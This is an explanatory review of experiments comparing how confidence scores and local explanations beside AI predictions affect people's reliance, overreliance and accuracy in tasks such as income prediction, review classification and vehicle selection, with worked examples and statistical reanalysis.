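# Confidence Scores Versus Explanations of AI Predictions: What Head-to-Head Experiments Show

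## What the experiments compare and how they measure reliance

In AI-assisted decision making, a model makes a prediction about a case, and a person makes the final decision and is free to follow the prediction or ignore it. For example, a hospital model may predict which patients will soon be readmitted, while doctors plan their care. A court model may estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, while a judge decides on bail. Such models make mistakes, so the person can err either by following a wrong prediction (overreliance) or by rejecting a right one (underreliance).

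An interface can show a confidence score or a local explanation beside a prediction to help people decide whether to rely on it. A confidence score is a number for how likely this one prediction is to be right, and a local explanation is an account of why the model made it. The argument for showing the score is that people should rely on the model where it is likely to be right and on their own judgement elsewhere. The argument for showing the explanation is that people can check the model's reasons and reject a prediction whose reasons make no sense. But an explanation may also simply make the model seem competent, in which case people will follow wrong predictions more readily than they would without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) considered both effects plausible and did not predict which would be larger. Experiments are needed to find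 out, and what they can show depends on what they compare and how they measure reliance.

### One trial

In a typical trial, a person sees a case and answers unaided, then sees the AI's prediction, with or without extra information, and gives a final answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants saw a table of eight attributes from a 1994 census record, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

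The two-step format comes from older research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. It is now the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found the two-step format in 20. Four studies, some of which ran several experiments, used a one-step trial.

In a one-step trial, the case and the prediction appear together and the person answers once. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used this format. It is arguably closer to how people meet an AI tool at work, but it doesn't show what the person would have answered alone. When the final answer matches the AI's, the AI may have changed the person's mind, or the two may have agreed from the start. A two-step trial resolves this by recording the person's own answer first. But people who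 have just committed to an answer have already thought about the case, which many users of a real tool would not have done. Reliance rates from one format are therefore a poor benchmark for rates from the other.

### What appears beside the prediction

The confidence score is usually the probability that the model assigns to the label it predicts, so in a yes-or-no task it runs from 50% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues expressed it as a frequency, telling participants how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar individuals, because people understand frequencies more easily than probabilities. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) printed a percentage under the button that the AI recommended. For one book review, the AI recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence, but the review was negative.

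Confidence scores are calibrated if about 80% of the predictions marked 80% are right, and likewise for other scores. Models are not automatically calibrated, and neural networks in particular tend to be overconfident. Bansal and colleagues found that RoBERTa, the language model behind their review classifier, produced badly calibrated scores, so they used held-out data to rescale the scores before showing them to anyone. Zhang and colleagues checked their income model and found that its probabilities already matched the outcomes. An experiment with uncalibrated scores tests how people respond to misleading numbers. Even when scores are calibrated, people can't tell from them which of the predictions marked 80% are wrong, only about how many.

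Stated accuracy, by contrast, is a single figure for how often the model is right overall, and it is the same for every case. It can make people follow the model more or less in general, but it cannot help them decide which predictions to rely on.

Local explanations come in several kinds, which Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, sort by form:

- Feature importance gives the weight of each part of the input. Zhang and colleagues drew one bar per attribute, orange if it pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000 and blue if it pushed the other way. For text, the usual display is highlighting. Schemmer and colleagues coloured the words of a hotel review that moved their classifier towards "fake" or "genuine", in three strengths.
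- Similar cases come with their known outcomes. A predicted house price might appear next to comparable homes and their actual prices.
- A rule is an if-then statement, for instance that an applicant with no missed payments and little debt gets the loan.
- A counterfactual gives a small change that would flip the prediction, such as $10,000 more income for a refused loan applicant.
- A written rationale argues for the prediction in prose. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short justification of why a given student would pass or fail a course, and the text appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

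Explanations differ enough in kind that a result for one may not carry over to another. Feature-based explanations, such as bar charts, show only how the model weighed the case. Example-based explanations show similar cases with their true outcomes, which are evidence about the world. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compared feature-based explanations, example-based explanations, a combination of the two, and no explanation, with 274 participants. No explanation style improved reliance compared with showing the prediction alone, and the displays that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

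### Four conditions and the designs built from them

Crossing the two additions gives four possible screens.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Prediction only (P) | Prediction and explanation (E) |
| Score | Prediction and score (C) | Prediction, score and explanation (B) |

A full factorial design includes all four screens, with participants assigned to them at random. Each letter here stands for the average result under that screen, either accuracy or some measure of reliance. C − P is then the effect of a score alone, E − P is the effect of an explanation alone, and B − C is the effect of adding an explanation when a score is already shown. The interaction, (B − C) − (E − P), is how much the score changes the explanation's effect. It is negative if an explanation helps mainly by indicating the model's uncertainty, because a score then makes the explanation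 redundant. It is positive if people use a low score as a cue to read the explanation closely.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates how to read such a design, although its second factor is the form of the advice rather than a confidence score. Participants received either one fused recommendation or advice decomposed by type of input, each with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with fused advice and by 3.8 points with decomposed advice. An experiment with only one form of advice could not have shown that the effect might differ with the other.

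A ladder design adds one item at a time, going from P to C to B. It yields C − P and B − C, but no condition shows an explanation without a score, so E − P stays unknown. If B equals C, the explanation may be worthless, or it may help a good deal on its own but duplicate what the score already supplies. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, every condition with an AI showed the score. They reasoned that most models can easily produce a score, so an explanation should have to improve on it. That is the right comparison for a designer who already displays scores, but it can't show which of the two displays is better. Zhang and colleagues compared P, C and E, but had no group that saw both a score and an explanation.

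Experimenters can also add information in stages within a single trial. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a multi-stage reveal, showing the prediction before its explanation, to separate the effects of the two. Comparing each participant's responses before and after the explanation removes chance differences between groups. However, participants have already reacted to the prediction by the time they see the explanation, and it may well influence them less than if the two had appeared together.

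### Showing a score and having a high score

Two comparisons are easy to confuse: one between people who see confidence scores and people who do not, on the same cases, and one between high-score and low-score cases. People might follow the AI more on high-score cases even if the score were hidden, because those cases tend to differ in other ways, such as how plausible the prediction looks. So if everyone in an experiment sees the score, a difference in reliance between high-score and low-score cases does not establish that showing the score caused it.

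Trust is calibrated when people follow the AI more where it is more likely to be right. To show that displaying a score improves calibration, an experiment must find that the gap in how often people follow the AI between high-score and low-score cases is larger among people who see the score than among people who do not. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison possible by dividing the range of confidence scores from 50% to 100% into five bands and drawing eight cases from each band for every participant, whether or not that participant saw scores.

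In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications and relied on the AI more when its confidence was high. The six conditions were no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with one of four explanation styles. The experiment didn't vary whether people who saw the prediction also saw its confidence score, so it can't show how much more they would have followed the high-confidence predictions without seeing the score.

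### The measures

Reliance is behaviour, adopting or rejecting a prediction, whereas trust is an attitude. The two can come apart, as when a customer distrusts a bank adviser and takes the advice regardless. Zhang and colleagues speak of trust but measure it through what people do, and the main measures in this literature are likewise counts of decisions:

- Agreement percentage: of all cases, the share in which the final answer matches the AI's.
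- Switch percentage: of the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

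Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures, which should be read together because a person who always follows the AI gets a perfect score on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. In their experiment, highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance fell only slightly, from 72% to 69%. It would have fallen further if the highlights had simply made people defer more to the AI.

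Complementary performance is an outcome measure that requires a person and an AI together to be more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues consider it the right standard for a human-AI team, because a team that does worse than its AI could improve by removing the person. That argument doesn't apply where law or ethics requires a human to decide, but the measure still shows whether the person adds to accuracy.

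### Forty cases

In an invented example, a person answers 40 yes-or-no cases before seeing an AI's predictions. The AI is right on 30 cases, and the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and is therefore wrong, on 10 of them. The AI is wrong on the other 10 cases, and the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and is therefore right, on 6 of them. After seeing the predictions, the person switches to the AI's answer on 7 of the 10 disagreements where the AI is right and 3 of the 6 where it is wrong. The starting accuracies, 65% for the person and 75% for the AI, are those that Zhang and colleagues observed in their first experiment.

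| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The person disagreed with the AI on 16 cases and switched to its answer on 10, a switch percentage of 62.5%. They had agreed from the start on the other 24, so the final answers match the AI's in 34 cases, or 85% agreement. Relative AI reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The final answers are right in 30 cases, or 75%. This is ten percentage points better than the person alone but no better than the AI alone, so the pair does not achieve complementary performance.

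Agreement is the less precise measure of reliance. If people never abandon an answer that they share with the AI, agreement here cannot fall below 60%, even if they never switch to the AI's answer when they disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement because cases of initial agreement do not clearly show reliance.

Recording the person's first answer also changes what counts as overreliance. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 cases and the person ends up with its answer on 7. Judged by final answers alone, the overreliance rate is 70%. But if the person had already got 4 of those 7 wrong unaided, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3 of the 6 cases they first answered correctly, a rate of 50%. Raees and Papangelis counted ten studies that used the older definition, based only on the final answer,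 and ten that used the definition from Schemmer and colleagues, so two papers that report overreliance can be measuring different quantities.

The same 10 switches can lead to different accuracy depending on where they fall. If all of them fall on cases where the AI is right, the person ends with 36 right answers, or 90%. If 6 fall on cases where the AI is wrong and 4 on cases where it is right, the person ends with 24, or 60%. Switch percentage and agreement are the same throughout. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build on this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI given disagreement, and they split the accuracy that people lose into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. In the original example, the person follows the AI about as often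 as they should, since there are 10 switches and 10 disagreements on which the AI is right, so the loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Switching at random on 62.5% of disagreements would have led to about 71% accuracy on average, only a case or two fewer than the person got right.

Marusich and colleagues found a similar result with 320 participants. People followed the AI more often when its predictions came with neutrally worded explanations than when they saw the predictions alone, but their accuracy did not change detectably. An exploratory breakdown suggests this is because many of the additional predictions they followed were wrong.

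Better calibration need not raise accuracy either. Suppose that the AI gives 20 of the 40 cases a high score and is right on 18 of them, and gives the other 20 a low score and is right on 12. The person disagrees with the AI on 6 high-score cases, where the AI is right in 5, and on 10 low-score cases, where the AI is also right in 5. Without seeing the score, the person switches at much the same rate in both groups. Now suppose the person sees the score and uses it perfectly, switching on every high-score disagreement and on no low-score one. Relative self-reliance rises from 50% to 83%, and relative AI reliance falls from 70% to 50%. The final answers are right in 18 high-score cases and 12 low-score cases, or 30 out of 40 (75%), the same as before.

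Falling back on their own judgement in the low-score cases gains the person nothing, because the person alone and the AI are each right 60% of the time there. The result comes from the error overlap, the extent to which the two fail on the same cases, and not from a fault in the score or in how the person used it. Had the person's first answers been right on all 8 of the AI's low-score errors instead of 5, the same use of the same score would have produced 33 right answers, or 82.5%.

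## Confidence alone against explanations alone

### Hotel reviews

One early experiment compared an explanation with a stated accuracy rather than a confidence score. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had written the fake ones for an earlier study. For each display, 80 workers judged 20 reviews each in one-step trials. A linear classifier was right on 87% of the same reviews.

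| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap raised accuracy almost as much as the accuracy statement did. But the statement could only raise reliance in general.

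The heatmap seems to have worked in much the same way. People who saw it followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. If they had picked those reviews at random, they would have been right on 0.87 × 78.7% + 0.13 × 21.3%, or 71.2%, of all reviews, but they were right on 72.5%. Those figures imply they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, people followed the classifier on 73.4% of reviews, which was less than with the real heatmap but more than with the label alone.

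Even workers who read that the classifier was about 50% accurate followed it more than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. This effect nearly disappeared when the statement added that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10, which suggests that many people had not understood the percentage.

Zhang and colleagues objected that people performed at chance on this task while the classifier performed far better, so any display that increased reliance would also increase accuracy. They wanted a task where people and the model perform about equally well, to test whether people can rely on a model selectively.

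### Income predictions with a score

People were only ten percentage points behind the model on Zhang and colleagues' income task. To get them that close, the researchers gave them 20 practice cases with feedback and added a column to the table of attributes. For each attribute, the column showed how many people out of 10 with the same value earned more than $50,000.

The first experiment had 72 participants and varied three things, which made eight combinations with nine people in each:

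- Half of the participants saw the confidence score and half did not.
- Half saw the model's prediction. The other half had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without knowing its answer.
- Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and they knew that it did. This model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on test data), so the comparison was about whether people rely less on a model when they believe they know more than it does.

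Only the score significantly affected how often people switched to the model's answer, and people who saw it switched more often overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). An F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 suggests no effect. The effect of showing the score depended strongly on the confidence level (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001), which matters for trust calibration. Above 80% confidence, people who saw the score switched much more often than people who did not. Between 50% and 80% the two groups were similar, though below 60% the people who saw the score seemed to switch slightly less.

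People who did not see the score switched at about the same rate at every confidence level (F(4,128) = 1.84, p = .126). High-confidence predictions were not noticeably more persuasive in themselves, so the score must have caused most of the difference. The pattern was similar whether or not people could see the prediction. This is a demanding test, because people who could not see it had only the score to go on when deciding whether to delegate.

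*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes the evidence on confidence scores as mixed and cites two studies in which showing them had little effect on reliance. In one, people also saw the model's stated accuracy, which may have drawn their attention away from the score.

The confidence score didn't improve final accuracy in the income task, even though people used it sensibly. At high confidence, people and the model seldom disagreed, so the extra switching changed few answers. At low confidence, relying on their own judgement helped people little, because those cases tended to be hard for them too. Rejecting the model's least certain predictions improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases, and in this experiment people were less accurate at every confidence level.

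### Income predictions with an explanation

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with their bar chart of the attributes. They calculated the bars with the Shapley method, which takes the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output, and divides it among the attributes. Each attribute's share is the average change in the output when that attribute is added, across every possible order of adding the attributes.

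In principle, people can infer the model's confidence from the chart. If the bars pointing in opposite directions nearly cancel out, confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues expected that people might notice this and switch less often in such cases.

People who saw the chart switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, much like people who saw the prediction alone. Their final accuracy was no better, and perhaps slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning don't think to add up the bars, and instead check whether the main reasons look sensible. Marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looks equally sensible whether or not the model is confident.

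This experiment is the direct comparison between a score and an explanation, but it is very small. Zhang and colleagues separately recruited nine people to see the chart and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the score and one that had seen only the prediction. They did not randomly assign people between the chart and the other two displays, so the groups may have differed from the start.

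With nine people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. Even if two such groups had the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −1 to +1 standard deviations, so the chart could have helped or harmed people considerably without the experiment detecting it.

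### Checking the statistics

Zhang and colleagues also reported statistics that cannot all be correct. They found that the three groups differed in how often they switched (F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028). They then compared the groups in pairs with Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, and reported p < .001 for score against explanation, p = .011 for score against prediction only, and p = .66 for explanation against prediction only. The first two of these p-values are too small to be consistent with the overall F.

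To see why, let *n* be the number of people in each group, *D* the difference between the highest and lowest group averages, and *V* the error variance. Tukey's statistic for the highest and lowest groups is

q = D / √(V/n).

With three equal groups, the overall F is

F = nS / 2V,

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between each group average and the overall average. For a given *D*, *S* is smallest when the third group lies exactly halfway between the other two, and it then equals D²/2. So F is at least nD²/4V, which is q²/4. Turning this round gives

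q ≤ √(4F) = √(4 × 4.17) = 4.08.

With three groups and 24 degrees of freedom, q must reach 3.53 for p = .05 and 4.55 for p = .01. A value of 4.08 corresponds to a p of about .02, so no pair of groups could have produced p = .011, let alone p < .001. The pairwise tests must have used a different error term from the overall test. The software may have treated each person's results at the five confidence levels as independent observations, which would give 135 observations from 27 people.

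The results can be roughly corrected because a different error term changes all three pairwise statistics by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The reported p-values imply that the gap between the score and prediction-only conditions was about 3.4 times the gap between the prediction-only and explanation conditions. Combining that ratio with the overall F gives q ≈ 3.9 (p ≈ .03) for score against explanation and q ≈ 3.0 (p ≈ .10) for score against prediction-only.

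There is some evidence that people switched more often with the score than with the chart, but it is much weaker than the paper reports, and a higher switching rate isn't necessarily better. The more relevant result is that the effect of confidence level on switching differed between the three groups (F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001), which doesn't depend on the pairwise tests. The first experiment, with 72 people, also supports the claim that the score helps people calibrate their trust, although the two experiments are not independent because they share data. The claim that explanations fail to calibrate trust is based on nine people and one kind of chart.

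Explanations also failed to raise accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, although people became more confident in their answers after reading them.

### A robot's confidence and its sensor readings

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an experiment that predates the income study. Separate groups received a confidence score or an explanation, and both helped. Participants searched buildings in a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. They then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. If they entered a dangerous building without it, they had to restart the mission.

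One group received only the robot's verdict. A second group also received the robot's confidence, such as 78%, and a third received the verdict with an explanation that listed what the robot's chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen.

With the reliable robot, neither addition made a significant difference. With the faulty one, both did:

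| Faulty robot | People | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Verdict and confidence | 19 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 18 | 87.0% | 93.7% |

The score and the explanation did not differ significantly, but with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.95 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

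A score improved decisions here but not in the income task because a low score meant something different in each. When the robot's faulty camera missed a gunman, its other sensors could still pick up signs of danger, and the conflict lowered its confidence. Its errors therefore tended to come with low scores, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people could have learned a simple rule, such as ignoring any verdict with a score below 75%. No such rule would have worked in the income task, where even the predictions with the lowest scores were right more often than not.

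People who see the sensor readings can work out that the camera is broken, an advantage that their decisions don't capture. People who see only the score know that the robot is unsure but not what to repair. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a version of the experiment with two kinds of sensor explanation, one covering two sensors and the other three. Better explanations again went with better decisions when the robot was faulty.

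### Choosing a vehicle

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from a larger experiment with a more demanding task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, on how much each of these mattered for the mission, and on route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

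The explanation was a set of charts that showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. The adviser's errors came from leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, and the charts showed these errors. A student could compare the charts with the map and find, for example, that the adviser had left out the rain. Every student did 100 missions with the charts and 100 with only a simpler display of how the adviser weighted the three criteria.

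About half of the students also saw a confidence score in words. The adviser was either "highly" confident, which students learned meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. The labels were accurate, since 45 of every 50 "highly" confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of every 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

Tatasciore and colleagues measured how often students accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. They combined the two rates into d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero if people can't tell right advice from wrong and rises as they get better at it. The last column of the table follows from the two rates, given that 75% of the advice was right.

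| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 81.8% |
| Score only | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 83.3% |
| Explanation only | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 86.5% |
| Both | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 86.5% |

The explanation improved sensitivity (F(1,129) = 24.53, p < .001) and the score did not (F < 1). Tatasciore and colleagues did not report a direct test of explanation only against score only, but their averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate one. The difference of 0.35 is about a third of a standard deviation (p ≈ .04). Students also made correct decisions faster with the explanation, even though they had more to look at.

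However, almost all of the improvement came from students accepting correct advice more often, which reduced underreliance. Overreliance stayed about the same, since students rejected wrong advice about as often with the charts as without them, even though the charts contained the evidence of the error.

The score did affect students' decisions. They accepted right advice more often when the adviser was highly confident than when it was somewhat confident (91% against 87%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). Tatasciore and colleagues had assigned the confidence labels at random, separately for missions with right advice and missions with wrong advice. The missions labelled highly confident were therefore no easier on average, so the label itself must have caused the difference.

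As in the income task, people followed high-confidence advice more but were no more accurate overall. The score probably had little to offer here, and the result cannot be explained by people finding the low-confidence cases harder. Under the standard model of signal detection, someone with a sensitivity of 1.8 who knows only that the adviser is right 75% of the time can reach about 85% accuracy. Someone who also knows which advice is 90% reliable and which is 60% reliable, and uses this perfectly, can reach about 87%. An experiment with about 65 people per group would probably miss a gain of two percentage points. People can use the score to decide how sceptical to be of the advice, but the charts gave them new evidence about the case, which can raise accuracy by much more.

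Earlier work with pilots suggests that people may also use confidence scores too crudely. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on decisions about ice forming on aircraft. Pilots who saw a confidence level that changed with the situation were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many of them reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

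### A null result with common-sense questions

In the widest comparison of displays, no display changed what people did. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 286 people to eight groups of about 36. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, with suggestions from a virtual agent. One group saw a probability for each answer and another saw no explanation. The others saw explanations such as similar cases, feature importance, a decision tree or a counterfactual.

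Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, trust, or how often people accepted the agent's suggestions. The groups did differ in how well they thought the agent explained itself, rated on a scale from 30 to 210. Probabilities averaged 145, lower than every kind of explanation and lower than the 158 from the group that saw no explanation. Counterfactuals scored highest, at 177. A sentence stating what percentage of experts had chosen the answer scored 166, although it gives much the same kind of information as a probability. The wording evidently affects how people rate a score, whether or not it affects their decisions.

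The experiment provides little evidence about how people use a real model's confidence. The researchers wrote all the displays by hand, including the probabilities, and when the agent was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported the wrong answer. They also told participants that a different agent was answering each question, so people had no reason to learn when to trust any one agent. The questions needed only common sense, so people may have had little use for any help.

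### Spoken answers and language models

Some experiments that appear to compare a confidence score with an explanation actually compare the score alone with the score plus an explanation. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), people accepted or rejected a voice assistant's answers to factual questions. Their accuracy was 57.2% with the answer alone, 68.1% when the assistant also stated its confidence, and 75.6% when it stated its confidence and read out a supporting sentence from Wikipedia. The last increase shows only that adding the sentence to the confidence score helped, although González and colleagues present it as an explanation outperforming confidence.

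Recent work on language models has mostly tested confidence information and explanations in separate experiments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Citing sources reduced overreliance, and so did inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers, presumably because people noticed them. Another experiment, with 400 participants, tested three ways of discouraging overreliance, one of which was to mark the individual words the model was uncertain about. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Because the two experiments used different tasks and measures, comparing their results can't show whether confidence information or explanations help a language model's users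 more.

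## Adding explanations to a displayed confidence score

Many AI tools already show a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues tested whether adding explanations makes people more accurate, using 1,626 participants across three tasks. In every task, people with the AI's help were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the score produced no significant further gain.

### Matching the AI to the people

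Earlier studies had often found that explanations raised people's accuracy, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% of the time with an AI, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. In such cases, as with the hotel reviews, anything that makes people defer more to the AI raises their accuracy. The gap between people and the model was smaller in Zhang and colleagues' income task, but the model was still more accurate.

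Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. In one task, participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, and in another they did the same for book reviews. In the third, they answered four-option reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
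|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy of people alone in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI on the chosen cases | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Cases on which the AI was wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The participants, crowd workers in the United States, saw each case together with the AI's recommendation, answered once, and immediately learned whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 84% and missed the bonus.

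Each display had about 100 participants. The total of 1,626 counts everyone recruited, including people who failed a screening test. The reported numbers for the law-school questions are inconsistent. A 35% pass rate among 508 recruits would leave about 178 people, too few for five groups of 100. The 508 may instead be the number who finished the task.

### The displays

One group in each task worked unaided. The others all saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation:

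- Score only: no explanation.
- Top answer explained: reasons for the recommended answer. On the reviews, these were highlighted words that counted towards it.
- Top two explained: reasons for the recommended answer and for the runner-up, in different colours.
- Adaptive explanation: reasons for the top answer alone when the AI's confidence was high, and for the top two when it was low.

The review tasks had two versions of the adaptive explanation. In one, LIME, a standard method, selected the highlighted words by estimating how much each influenced the prediction. In the other, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. This expert version was meant to show how much better higher-quality explanations might work.

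The law-school questions had only expert-written explanations, because the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones. They took the explanation of each correct answer from a test-preparation book and cut it to two sentences at most. They then wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same tone and of similar length. As a result, when the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants read an argument roughly as polished as those for right answers.

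The law-school scores were also unusual because the interface rescaled the scores for the two most likely answers to add up to 100%. This made them higher than the model's own probabilities. For example, if the model gave its four options 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, participants saw 62.5% beside the first.

### No gain over the score

On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided participants and 84% for the AI. The same display produced relative accuracy gains over unaided people of 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on law-school questions. Participants who also saw explanations outperformed both unaided people and the AI, but none of the explanation displays was significantly better than the score alone.

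The table gives z statistics, each of which is the difference between two displays divided by its standard error. A positive value means the display named first did better, and a value above about 2 or below about −2 would be significant.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer explained vs score only | −1.18 (p = .24) | 1.23 (p = .22) | 0.43 (p = .64) |
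| Adaptive explanation vs score only | −1.02 (p = .31) | 1.08 (p = .28) | 0.16 (p = .87) |
| Top answer explained vs top two explained | 0.85 (p = .40) | 0.81 (p = .42) | 0.42 (p = .68) |

A non-significant difference may only mean that an experiment was too small, so it helps to calculate how large a benefit the data leave possible. On beer reviews, average accuracy was 0.89 with the score alone (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.88 with the top answer explained (standard deviation 0.06). Group sizes ranged from 93 to 101. With 97 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

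√(0.05²/97 + 0.06²/97) ≈ 0.0079.

Multiplying this standard error by the reported z of −1.18 gives a difference of −0.9 percentage points, which is more precise than the difference between the rounded averages. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2.5 to +0.6 points.

Each of the 50 reviews is worth two percentage points, so the interval rules out a gain of one or more correct reviews per person, but not a loss of about one. However, the interval accounts only for differences between participants. Everyone judged the same 50 reviews, with the same eight AI errors, so a different set of reviews might have produced a different result.

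A benefit is harder to rule out on the other two tasks. If accuracy varied as much between people on book reviews as on beer reviews, the interval for book reviews would be about −0.6 to +2.5 points. If the standard deviation on the law-school questions were 10 points, the interval would be about −2 to +3 points. The average effect across the three tasks is 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.18. Even an average effect of 0.2, conventionally considered small, is therefore unlikely.

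Every participant who saw an explanation also saw the score, so these results show only what explanations add to a score, not which of the two works better. The results also don't show that the score itself helped, because no group saw the recommendation without it.

### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

The overall averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw its top answer explained were more accurate than people who saw only the score, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions. An earlier pilot study on beer reviews, with 150 people and a simpler model, showed the same pattern. Psychologists already knew that an explanation can make people agree with a claim even when the explanation is wrong. Bansal and colleagues describe their study as the first to show this on a large scale in people's final decisions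 with an AI. But they did not report significance tests for this pattern, which depends on only seven or eight AI errors per task.

It may seem odd that greater acceptance of an AI that is right 84% of the time didn't raise accuracy. The change in accuracy on the reviews is

0.84 × (gain where the AI is right) − 0.16 × (loss where the AI is wrong).

For the two to cancel out, the loss in accuracy where the AI is wrong must be 5.25 times the gain where it is right. That is quite possible, because people already accept most right predictions and have little left to gain there. If people with only the score accept 95% of the AI's right predictions on beer reviews, their overall accuracy of 89% implies that they reject 57.5% of its wrong ones. Out of 50 reviews, they would then disagree with the AI on about 2.1 where it is right and 4.6 where it is wrong. If an explanation persuades them to switch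 to the AI's answer in a tenth of each group, they correct an average of 0.21 mistakes and make 0.46 new ones. Their accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which is well within the interval.

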